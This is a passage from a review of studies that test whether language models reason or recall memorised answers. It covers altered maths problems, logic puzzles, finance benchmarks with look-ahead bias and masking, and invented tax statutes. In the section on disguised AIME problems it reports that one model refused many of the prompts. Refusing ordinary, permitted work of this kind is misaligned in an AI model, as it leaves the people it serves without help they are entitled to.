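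The gaps could come from memorization or from the new versions being harder. The new versions of the SIXTEEN problem use random strings of up to sixteen letters, which a model may miscount. In another problem, the original spinners are labelled with single digits, but the program that generates new versions allows labels as high as 100,000. Srivastava and colleagues didn't prompt the models to reason step by step, and they warned that better prompting would probably shrink the gaps.

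*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate mathematics contest. The researchers wrote programs that vary 100 of its problems. In one problem, the solver must count the points on a grid that can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral. Enlarging the grid from 2011 to 4680 changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398. But only 37 of the programs change a number. The other 63 change only names and wording, so a memorised answer is still correct.

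All nineteen models scored lower on the new versions. The size of the drop is unclear for the best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 19.6 points, or 46.8 percent of the model's score, while the results section reports 17 percent. The 17 percent must also be a share of the score, because the same passage reports a 36 percent drop for GPT-4o, which solved only 19 percent of the full set of originals and so could not have lost 36 points.

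Gulati and colleagues also used extra training to contaminate a model on purpose, which is a good way to find out what a test can detect. Before the training, the model solved 23 percent of the originals and 12 percent of the variants. Afterwards it solved 80 and 33 percent, so the gap grew from 11 points to 47. The rise on the variants does not necessarily mean that the model's reasoning improved, because a model that had only memorised answers would also do better on the 63 renamed problems. Reporting the two kinds of variant separately would have shown whether the rise came from reasoning or memorisation.

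Disguising a problem also leaves its answer unchanged. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguises problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, in thirteen ways. Some versions spell every word backwards, and others weave in the text of a second problem. The prompt always explains how to recover the original. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the disguises well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the prompts. The worst-affected open model's accuracy fell by an average of 54 percent. These results show how well models handle awkward text but, like those from any surface variant, they reveal little about recall.

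### The same plan in a new setting

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested different kinds of change separately. They made five versions of each of the 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four only rename the variables, using names that range from helpful words to gibberish such as "qzxwvtnp". The fifth changes the mathematical setting and the answer but can be solved with the same plan as the original.

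A problem from 1938, for example, asks which proportions maximize the volume of a buoy with a cone at each end, for a given surface area. In the new version, the buoy has only one cone. The steps are the same, but the original ends in a simple ratio and the new version in a cubic equation.

Across eighteen models, gibberish names lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, and the new setting lowered it by about 10. Many of the new problems were harder, as the cubic equation suggests. Hao and colleagues had another language model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any scores. It judged the two versions equally hard in 537 pairs and the new version harder in 487. In the pairs judged equally hard, accuracy fell by an average of only 3.4 points.

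The original problems in the equal pairs were also harder, so scores had less room to fall. Scores fell by about 16 percent of their original value on these pairs and 35 percent on the whole set. Extra difficulty therefore seems to explain about half of the drop, if the language model's judgements are reliable.

The models were erratic on the renamed problems. The typical model missed about 40 percent of the renamed versions of problems it had solved. Its overall score hardly fell, so it must also have solved many renamed problems whose originals it had missed, and memory of the originals can't explain those gains.

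Hao and colleagues later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a smaller sample of 76 pairs. It scored 56.6 percent on the original problems and 32.9 percent on those in new settings. This drop of 23.7 points is larger than any in the main study, but the sample includes pairs in which the new problem is harder, so the drop doesn't show that newer models rely more on memory.

### Edits that defeat the old method

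A model that has memorised a method can solve every version of a problem for which that method works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes edits that make the original method fail. Twelve PhD students edited each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways, changing as little text as possible. The "simple" edit changes only the answer, while the "hard" edit also changes the method needed to reach it.

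In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. Changing the number of people to twelve would be a simple edit, because the same method gives 12/220, or 3/55.

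In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order. The first and second presenters must sit next to each other, and so must the second and third. The person in the middle seat therefore has to present second, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible orders, so the answer falls from 1/12 to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in ten of twenty attempts. In about three of its ten mistakes, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

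| Model | Original (%) | Simple edit (%) | Hard edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple edits are good at detecting memorised answers. MetaMath 13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, solved 32 percent of the original problems from MATH's public training set but only 5 percent of those from its test set. After a simple edit, it solved between 7 and 8 percent of the problems from each set. It had evidently memorised many of the training problems. Simple edits made little difference for most of the stronger models, and Huang and colleagues found no gaps close to the size of those Srivastava's team had reported a year earlier.

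The hard edits separate reasoning from recall better than the simple ones because they work like rule variants. A model that relies on the memorised method for the seating problem gets the simple edit right but gives the recall answer, 1/12, on the hard one.

The size of the drop is much less informative, because the students made the hard versions require more advanced skills, and even a model with no memory of the originals would do worse on them. Huang and colleagues therefore read twenty errors on problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. Because they read only twenty errors, the true figure for o1-mini could be between about 20 and 60 percent. Even so, this estimate is better evidence of recall than the 16-point drop.

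They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard edit, because it followed the example too closely. A misleading example in the prompt can therefore lead a model to apply the wrong method even if it hasn't memorised anything. Testers who include worked examples should check that the examples don't use the old rule.

### Logic puzzles

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says Bob is a knave, and Bob says he and Ann are both knights. Then Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says at least one of them is a knave, then Ann is the knave and Bob is the knight.

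Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that makes puzzles with two to eight people. It then changes a statement, or part of one, and checks that the new puzzle has exactly one solution, different from the old one. Their memorisation score is

*L* = *A*(1 − *C*)

where *A* is the share of puzzles that a model solves and *C* is the share of those that it still solves after the change. A model that solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and then 45 of the changed versions of those 90, scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.45.

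Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.3 on three-person puzzles. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the researchers had just generated the puzzles and because an unreliable model can get a similar score by chance. For example, a model with a 50 percent chance of solving any puzzle has an expected score of 0.25.

Xie and colleagues got better evidence from models they trained themselves, because they knew exactly which puzzles these models had seen. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles with three or five people. But a small change to a puzzle often led to a wrong answer, and memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles.

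The same training also kept improving the models' accuracy on new puzzles as they memorised more of the old ones, even when the training data gave answers without reasoning. So models can memorise and learn to reason at the same time, and proof that a model has memorised one set of puzzles doesn't show that it would fail on another.

In one variant, the knights lie and the knaves tell the truth. The trained models got almost none of these puzzles right. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the changed rule. But the models had also just been trained on hundreds of puzzles with the usual roles, which alone could have caused these mistakes. Training a model on puzzles with made-up role names, then swapping their meanings, would help distinguish these explanations.

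*If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals* (Kumaraguru, 2026) describes CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 logic problems that conflict with common knowledge. In one example, all pigs are animals and all animals are birds, so all pigs are birds. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false. GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek families did 14 points worse on average when a problem contradicted real-world facts. Lampinen and colleagues had found a similar bias in people.

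Kumaraguru's team halved the gap to 7 points by first asking models whether the conclusion is true in the real world and then, in a separate prompt, whether the argument is valid. Overall accuracy also rose by 4 percent, but the gain disappeared when the team put both questions in one prompt. The models evidently had some logical ability that the usual prompt didn't bring out, much as GPT-4 did with sums in base nine. The result suggests that a notice about altered terms may work better in a separate message.

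### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent of these studies, tested eighteen current models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times.

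The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. On this measure the five models averaged 86 percent, from 80.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The measure is very strict. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

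C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Five correct tries out of six give 5/15, or one third. A single mistake in a family's 24 tries therefore cuts its score from 100 to 33 percent.

The researchers wrote new original problems for the test, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The originals were about as hard as the variants, and for each of the twelve best models, accuracy over four tries differed by at most 4.5 points between originals and variants. The fall from about 97 to 86 percent is therefore not a difference between scores on originals and scores on variants.

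The fall is a better guide to consistency, but it is still easy to misread. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, then with a single-try accuracy of 97.8 percent it would get sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70 percent of the time. It actually does so 92.4 percent of the time, because most of its mistakes are on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all eighteen models, such questions cause about half of the shortfall, and answers that vary from one try to the next cause the rest.

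Many of the remaining mistakes come from misreading pictures. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73 percent to visual errors such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. A second model gave almost the same figure. More reasoning helped much less on questions with pictures than on text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for whole families rose from 55 to 97.5 percent in mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision. *FormInv* (2026), which tests models on theorems restated in equivalent ways, found that the two reasoning models among its nine were the most consistent on hard theorems, although reasoning made no clear difference on easier ones.

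Recall shows up in a smaller group of mistakes, the 8 percent of wrong answers in which the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though a key condition was different. These mistakes make up less than 1 percent of all answers in the test. But most of the questions have no familiar version to recall, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model relies on memory when it can. To measure that, a tester would need to count only the altered riddles.

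The design makes the models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary easy questions. The researchers kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it, and they didn't test how consistent people are. People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly in a single try, which is below the best models' scores.

In the table, "Gap now" covers only models released in 2026, and "Gap then" covers older ones. A dash marks a missing figure.

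| Study | Type of change | Gap then | Gap now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GSM1k) | New questions of the same kind | Up to 8 points; little or none for the leading models | — |
| Srivastava and colleagues (functional MATH) | New numbers or letters | GPT-4: 15 points, with all four versions required | — |
| Gulati and colleagues (Putnam) | New names; new numbers in 37 of 100 problems | o1-preview: 17 or 47 percent of its score | — |
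| Golikov and colleagues (AIME) | Disguised text, same answer | Up to 54 percent on average for open models of 2025 | Small for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Hao and colleagues (Putnam) | New setting, same plan | About 10 points; 3.4 on equally hard pairs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 23.7 points, difficulty not matched |
| Huang and colleagues (MATH-Perturb) | Small edit that defeats the old method | o1-mini: 16 points | — |
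| Xie and colleagues (Knights and Knaves) | One statement changed, or the roles swapped | Memorisation score of about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles; almost none right with roles swapped | — |
| Kumaraguru (CounterLogic) | Logic that contradicts known facts | 14 points; 7 with two prompts | — |
| Kelly and colleagues (Humanity's First Exam) | Close variants of new, easy questions | — | At most 4.5 points for the twelve best models |

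## Finance: altered contracts and disguised market data

An altered-rule test needs a correct answer under the new terms. If a tester changes the interest rate in a loan agreement, anyone can compute what the borrower now owes, though testers have rarely altered contracts this way in finance. Market forecasts are harder to test because nobody can compute what a company's shares would have done if, for example, a 2022 news report had announced a loss instead of a profit. So testers mostly hide names and dates in market data and check whether the model behaves differently.

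### Calculations with fresh numbers

Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, applied the template method of GSM-Symbolic to finance. Their test covers 58 topics, from compound interest to cryptocurrency, with five templates for each. The hardest templates take about four steps. Of the 26 models tested, GPT-4.1 got the most final answers right, at 84.7 percent. Extra training in finance didn't help the smaller models much. The best of five finance models scored 52.8 percent, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a general model of similar size, scored 65.4 percent.

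An answer counts as correct if it is within 5 percent of the answer key, a margin that Xie and colleagues took from auditing practice. Some wrong formulas give answers within that margin. For example, $1,000 invested for five years at 5 percent a year grows to $1,276.28 with compound interest and to $1,250 with simple interest. The second figure is about 2 percent lower, so a model that used simple interest when the question called for compound interest would still pass.

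The test also scores the steps. *FinChain Benchmark for Financial Reasoning* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the project, warns that a model can reach the right figure through faulty steps, such as a skipped exponent. Experts rated the steps and final answers of 100 responses separately, and the two ratings had a correlation above 0.94, so such cases can't have been common in that sample.

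*FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 946 questions from 148 financial formulas. A program draws a value for every variable in a formula and hides one, which becomes the answer. With simple interest, for instance, the answer may be the interest, the principal, the rate or the time. A language model then writes a word problem in Chinese using the other values. Some questions combine as many as four formulas, with the result of one used in the next.

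Accuracy fell steeply as the chains of formulas grew longer. When reasoning step by step, GPT-4o solved 72.9 percent of the questions with one formula and 14.0 percent of those with four. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 88.4 to 42.1 percent. If a model's chance of success were the same for each formula in a chain, GPT-4o would have solved about 28 percent of the four-formula questions and Gemini about 61 percent, so linking the formulas must add some difficulty. These results can be explained without assuming that the models relied on memory.

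Two other findings have more to do with recall. Models did better when a question asked for the variable that people usually solve for, such as the interest, than when it asked for the time or the rate. They may have learned each formula mainly in its usual form, but the extra step of rearranging it could also explain the difference. Models also tended to replace valid but extreme values with more typical ones. He and colleagues worry about this because extreme values do occur in market crises. The same tendency could affect tests that use altered rules, since a model that replaces an unusual number may do the same to an unusual clause.

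### Real contracts, unaltered

A loan covenant is a financial condition that a borrower must meet, such as keeping debt to no more than three times annual earnings. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) collected 143 covenants from credit agreements that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They then made up 1,064 compliance certificates, the reports in which borrowers give lenders their figures. Each certificate put the borrower 1 or 5 percent outside the limit, or 1, 5 or 20 percent inside it. The model had to judge whether the borrower complied, how far earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more the borrower could owe.

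Llama 3.3 70B answered 94.6 percent of the questions correctly when the borrower had 20 percent to spare, but only 52.2 percent when the borrower was just over the limit. The drop looks like a difficulty with calculation rather than a sign of recall. Overall, the model was right about compliance 91.6 percent of the time and about the fall in earnings 67.9 percent of the time. The earnings question has a negative answer once a borrower is in breach, which is easy to get wrong.

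A test that altered the covenants would need certificates like those of Hall and Eiers, who left the covenants unchanged. A borrower with debt of $310 million and earnings of $100 million has a ratio of 3.1, which breaches a limit of 3.0 but complies with an altered limit of 3.2. If its debt were $250 million, it would comply with both limits, so a question about it couldn't show which limit the model used.

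They also trained a small model to translate each covenant into a formula, which a separate program then applied to the certificates. Accuracy was 64.8 percent when the model answered directly, before the training, and 94.8 percent with this method. The method could help testers write answer keys for altered contracts, but one in eight of the formulas that worked on every certificate in the test was wrong on some other certificate.

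The minimum-payment clause used earlier comes from CreditCardQA, a set of 1,800 questions that Hiray and colleagues wrote about 27 real card agreements. GPT-5 scored highest of the 11 models, with 72.4 percent of its answers within 0.2 percent of the correct figure when it wrote a program for each one. The researchers then read 50 wrong answers by GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and each answer could have several faults.

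| Fault | Share of the 50 wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong rule or formula | 70 |
| Missed condition | 54 |
| Unnecessary steps | 18 |
| Faulty calculation | 14 |
| Misunderstood question | 8 |

With only 50 answers from one model, the true share for wrong rules could be from about 57 to 83 percent. Wrong rules were still clearly a bigger problem than arithmetic for this model. Typical mistakes were using simple interest where the agreement compounds it, and charging the purchase interest rate on a cash advance. The model may have been recalling how cards usually work. But the purchase rate is in the same agreement, so the model may instead have picked the wrong line. A tester could separate these explanations by altering the cash-advance rule so that the original rule, the purchase rate and the new rule all give different amounts.

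*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* describes a test in which models answered questions about complete financial statements with and without the formula for the requested figure. It reports that performance collapsed without the formula, so the models were evidently using the formulas supplied. Like removing the tax statute from GPT-3's prompt, this test can't show whether a model would follow a supplied formula that contradicted the one it remembered.

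### The missing test

None of these studies compares a contract's original terms with altered ones.

| Test | Where the rules come from | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| FinChain | Templates based on standard formulas | Numbers |
| FinMathBench | 148 standard formulas | Numbers, the unknown variable and the length of the chain |
| CovenantBench (Hall and Eiers) | 143 real covenants | The borrower's figures, dates and conditions |
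| CreditCardQA | 27 real card agreements | The facts in the question |

Some other tests come closer in one respect. *V-FiLLM* (2026) describes surface variants of financial tables, made by a program that empties or corrupts cells the calculation doesn't use, for instance by replacing a 5 with the letter S, as a scanner might. The answer stays the same, so these variants test whether a model is easily distracted. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026) includes a "counterfactual inference" task, but its hypothetical changes are to industry or policy data. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) has models extract the terms of fifteen real bond issues and three invented ones, but doesn't alter the real terms.

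As of late 2026, no published test appears to alter the payoff rule of a real security, though one would not be hard to build. It could use a convertible note, which is a loan to a young company that turns into shares when the company next raises money. Suppose an investor lends $90,000 at 8 percent simple interest and the note converts after 18 months, when the debt has grown to $100,800. The debt converts at the lower of two share prices: 20 percent below what the new investors pay, or $1.20, which is the $6 million "valuation cap" divided by the company's 5 million existing shares.

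If the new investors pay $2.00, the discounted price is $1.60. The cap price of $1.20 is lower, so the note converts into $100,800/$1.20, or 84,000 shares. The tester then changes "the lower of" to "the higher of" or "the average of". The table gives the number of shares under each rule for three prices.

| Conversion price | New investors pay $2.00 | New investors pay $1.50 | New investors pay $1.00 |
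|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two (original) | 84,000 | 84,000 | 126,000 |
| Higher of the two | 63,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| Average of the two | 72,000 | 84,000 | 100,800 |

The top row contains the recall answers. At $1.50 all three rules agree, so the tester should leave that price out. A model that always uses the cap price answers 84,000 every time. That answer looks like recall at $2.00 and is correct by luck at $1.00 under the "higher" rule. Asking about both prices exposes this shortcut.

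The average is probably the better variant because it is unusual but believable. A note with the "higher" rule works against its purpose, which is to give early investors a low price in return for taking a risk.

FinChain's 5 percent margin is too wide for grading these answers. A model that applied the original rule at $2.00 and also left out the interest would answer 75,000. This is only about 4 percent above the correct 72,000 for the average rule, so the margin would accept an answer with two mistakes. Because shares are whole numbers, the grader can require an exact match instead. A full test would also need templates for many other securities, such as preferred shares and bonds that the issuer can repay early.

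### Forecasts and look-ahead bias

Investors often backtest a trading method, meaning they test it on past data. The result is unreliable if the method uses information that nobody had at the time, an error known as look-ahead bias. In an ordinary backtest, this error comes from carelessly assembled data, but a language model can introduce it even when the data are clean, because it may have learned in training what happened next. For example, a model asked whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic or pessimistic may call it pessimistic because its training data also covered the 2008 crash.

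That example comes from *The Memorization Problem* by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), who found that GPT-4o had memorised a great deal of economic data. Given only a date, it could often state the exact level of a stock index or the unemployment rate to a tenth of a point. This ability disappeared for dates after the model's knowledge cutoff in October 2023.

Telling the model to ignore anything it knew from after 2010 did not stop it from using that knowledge. The researchers asked it to predict whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent in a given quarter. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0 percent for quarters from then until its real training cutoff, which is too accurate for genuine forecasting. For quarters after the real cutoff, its accuracy was 40 percent, though that figure is rough because only a few such quarters had passed.

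Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can measure a model's forecasting skill on data from before its training cutoff. A researcher wants to know how the model would have answered if its training had stopped on the date of the forecast, but that model doesn't exist, and the real one's training data includes the outcome. A correct forecast could therefore come from skill or memory. A poor forecast is also ambiguous, because a model told to ignore later events may have memorized the outcome and still answer as if it hadn't. The argument holds for forecasts taken alone, but other evidence, such as a separate measure of what the model remembers, can still help.

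Newer models still have this problem. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test that gave models monthly economic data with the date shown, hidden or changed. All six 2026-generation models showed signs of hindsight when they saw the date.

### Changed inputs, unchanged forecasts

Researchers can test whether a model's forecast relies on memory by changing the inputs and checking whether the forecast changes. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five trading systems, all built on GPT-4o. They used ten well-known stocks, including Apple and Tesla, at 30 important moments each between January 2022 and June 2023. They removed or rewrote news events, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and altered financial ratios. Between 69 and 82 percent of the predictions stayed the same,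 which the researchers took as evidence that the systems were recalling past outcomes.

An unchanged forecast is much weaker evidence of recall than an unchanged answer about a contract. If "lower of" becomes "higher of" in the contract and the model still answers 84,000 shares, it is wrong. If a price history changes and the model still forecasts "up", the forecast may be reasonable because the rest of the evidence still supports it.

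A system with a fixed habit would also produce these figures. Suppose it predicts "up" with probability *p* whatever the inputs. Its predictions before and after a change will agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This is 0.82 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.81, which match the highest and lowest figures in the study. An optimistic system with no memory of these stocks could therefore have got the same scores.

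Two additions would make the test more informative. The researchers could make the same changes to data from after the model's training cutoff, which it can't have memorized. If its predictions change just as little there, memory isn't the cause. They could also count how often an unchanged prediction matches what happened, much as a contract test counts answers that match the original contract.

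The study's other evidence is better. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about past prices and events, and average scores ranged from 85 to 93 percent depending on the type of question. They also compared the trading systems' returns in two half-year periods, one before the cutoff, in 2021, and one after it, in 2024. The market rose by about the same amount in both, but the systems' returns were 50 to 72 percent lower in the later period. Memory is a likely reason, but with only one period on each side of the cutoff, luck may explain some of the drop. People may also have designed the systems to suit the earlier market.

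### Hiding names and dates

Masking is meant to keep a model from recalling the outcome by hiding which company or year it is reading about. Some masks hide more than others. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes one that replaces each company name and stock symbol with a numbered placeholder but leaves the date in the prompt, so a model could still recall whether the whole market rose that month.

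*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more careful version, KTD-FIN, in which models trade shares of the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI300 index. It has four levels of masking: the model sees real stock symbols and dates, only real dates, only real symbols, or neither. Because the model can use research tools, the program also translates every request and result to keep masked symbols hidden. The prices and other figures stay accurate.

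The researchers then tested the full mask by giving ten leading models 200 masked cases each and asking them to name the stock, with five guesses, and the date. No model got both right in more than 1.5 percent of cases, even when dates up to a week and a half off in either direction counted as correct. The best model at naming the stock alone succeeded in 10.2 percent of cases, compared with about 1.7 percent for five random guesses among 300 companies, so the masked data still gave slight clues to the stock's identity.

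Text is much harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a furniture company's call with investors, with names, numbers, places and dates removed. The remaining text mentioned design centres, a delayed order and a change in tax law. The model correctly named Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

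In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of hiding companies' identities, using a wider range of companies. When a program replaced only names and numbers with placeholders, GPT-4o mini could still name 66.9 percent of the companies. When a language model also rewrote telltale passages, it could name 9.0 percent. The low figure is partly a result of the second method's design, which tries to identify the company after each round and starts again if it succeeds. A stronger model might identify more of the companies.

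A model's failure to name the company doesn't prove that masking has prevented recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy and use what it remembers about them.

### What changed when the names disappeared

In KTD-FIN's most striking result, a model bought a stock when it could see the symbol, calling it a "defensive blue-chip", but declined to trade in all 25 cases when the symbols were hidden. Zhu and colleagues describe the price data as identical in both conditions and conclude that the symbol had driven the trades. Their main results suggest a less dramatic reading. The table shows the median return over periods of about two months for Step-3.5-Flash, the only model they ran under all the conditions.

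| What the model could use | Return with symbols and dates visible (%) | Return with both hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock symbols only | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| A table of price data | −3.61 | −3.76 |
| Research tools | −2.11 | −1.83 |

With masked symbols, the model traded when it had price data and kept all its money in cash only when it had none. The 25 refusals therefore probably come from the symbols-only condition, where masking leaves a list of meaningless codes and declining to trade is sensible. The more informative result is that the same model traded when it saw only real symbols, because it must have been using what it remembered about the companies.

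Memory also affected the reasons the model gave. When the symbols were visible, it called one company a "liquor leader" and mentioned another's sharp rise on October 18, although neither fact was in the data. When everything was hidden, it wrote only about recent returns and volatility. But not every unsupported reason comes from memory. When only the symbols were hidden, the model used the generic phrase "fundamental support remains strong" about one stock, although it could not identify the company and had no information about its business.

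The effect on returns was small, at most 0.28 percentage points. Remembering a company's reputation seems to have helped little in predicting its price over two months. But this result comes from one model. The other nine traded only with the names masked, so nobody knows how much they would have gained from seeing them.

Returns are a poor measure of skill because they also reflect how the whole market and broad styles of investing performed. From January 2024 to April 2026, five of the ten masked models beat the index, which rose 36.9 percent, and Qwen3.6-Plus made 85.3 percent. When the researchers separated out the effects of the market and investing styles, they found that stock picking had added 0.2 points to Claude Opus 4.7's return and reduced the returns of the other nine models.

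### What a mask costs

Masking a company's identity also removes information needed to interpret the news. Suppose a retailer close to bankruptcy and a profitable technology firm each announce 10,000 layoffs. This is bad news for the retailer, but it may be a sign of discipline at the technology firm. With the names and numbers hidden, the two announcements are identical.

To measure how much masking itself hurts predictions, Wu and colleagues used 2,488 investor calls from after October 2023, when GPT-4o mini's training data ended. The model read the original and masked versions of each call and estimated the chance that the company's credit rating would be cut within a year. It could not have remembered the outcomes, so if masking only prevented recall, the model should have predicted equally well from both versions.

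The model's estimates predicted downgrades less well when the text was masked. For each one-standard-deviation increase in the model's estimate, the chance of a downgrade rose by 6.1 percentage points with the original text, compared with 4.7 and 4.9 points with the two kinds of masked text. When the researchers put the original and masked estimates into the same statistical model, the masked ones added no detectable predictive power. Leaving either the numbers or the names of companies and people unmasked recovered much more of the loss than leaving place names unmasked.

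Some researchers had treated the difference between original and masked results as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. This study shows that it is not a measure of memory, because a substantial difference remains where there is nothing to remember. Knowledge of a company can also get in the way. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 judged headlines better without the company's name, even for years covered by its training data. The difference between original and masked results therefore mixes at least three effects:

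original − masked = recall + lost information − distraction

The difference may be large without any recall, or small because distraction cancels out the effect of recall. KTD-FIN's effect on returns may be small for the same reason.

Data from both sides of the training cutoff can help separate these effects. The model cannot recall events from after the cutoff, so the difference there comes only from lost information and distraction. If those stay the same over time, subtracting the later difference from the earlier one leaves recall. Wu and colleagues also estimated results for the year before the cutoff. With the simpler mask, results for original and masked text differed by about 1.8 points before the cutoff and 1.4 after it, leaving 0.4 points for recall. This is well within the margin of error, so the model shows no clear sign of look-ahead bias on this task. The model may never have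 learned about rating cuts for ordinary companies, which get less press coverage than stock prices.

### Measuring recall directly

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory separately instead of trying to remove it. They give the model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, with no news at all, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible word, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the three answers. Their measure, Lookahead Propensity, is

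*LAP* = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

The value is near 1 when the model gives a definite answer and near 0 when it responds that it doesn't know. For July 29, 2020, Llama 3.3 70B gave a probability of 0.9999 that Kodak shares had risen. The day before, Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares then rose by as much as 318 percent. A backtest that showed the model the loan announcement and asked for a forecast would have revealed little about its judgement, because the model could have recalled the rise.

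*LAP* measures the model's confidence, and a confident model can still be wrong, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the recalled direction matched real price movements. It matched to some extent, but only where *LAP* was high. *LAP* also fell almost to zero in the year after the model's training data ended.

They then tested whether forecasts from news headlines work better where the model remembers more. A one-step improvement in the model's reading of a headline, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a 0.21 percent higher return the next day. This effect was about a third stronger when *LAP* was one standard deviation higher. For forecasts of company investment based on investor calls, the effect was about 12 percent stronger with the same increase in *LAP*, though this result was only just statistically significant.

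This is more direct evidence of look-ahead bias than a comparison of masked and original text, but it has an alternative explanation. Models remember dramatic days best, and headlines may also be more informative on those days. Gao and colleagues answer that the pattern disappears after the cutoff. But *LAP* is then close to zero for nearly every company and day, so the test could hardly have found a pattern even if headlines were more informative on dramatic days. A better check would compare days with large and small price movements after the cutoff.

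Forecasting events after a model's training cutoff remains the cleanest test, although each new model leaves a shorter period to test on. The stated cutoff is usually safe to use. Ren and colleagues report that the 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months before the cutoffs their makers stated.

Another option is to train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Ren and colleagues report that a strategy based on such models had a Sharpe ratio (extra return divided by volatility) of 0.95. Strategies based on two unrestricted models had ratios of 1.53 and 1.76. On these figures, at least 54 to 62 percent of the unrestricted models' apparent success was genuine. The share may be higher, because the restricted models had less text to learn from and may have been weaker as a result.

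## Law: altered statutes, minority rules and contract clauses

Unlike finance, law has a test that rewrites real rules and recomputes the answers. It builds on SARA, a set of tax-law sections and cases written in both English and Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from a list of facts and rules. Of the 376 cases, 100 ask how much tax somebody owes and 276 ask whether a statement is true. The Prolog version answers all of them correctly. A tester can change a number in the statute and run the program again to get a new answer key, as long as the English and the Prolog still match.

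### Statutes made of nonsense words

When Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SARA in 2023, they couldn't tell how far its patchy memory of the real tax code was affecting its answers. So they wrote a program that makes invented statutes out of nonsense words. One of them has three parts:

- Section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or parkinse.
- Section 1001(b) defines a "soultratessly" as any oxideney or chastiles.
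- Section 1001(c) defines a "parkinse" as any portle or frestes.

The question is whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis, a portle. It doesn't, because portles come under section 1001(c). GPT-3 restated the three definitions and then concluded that section 1001(b) applied.

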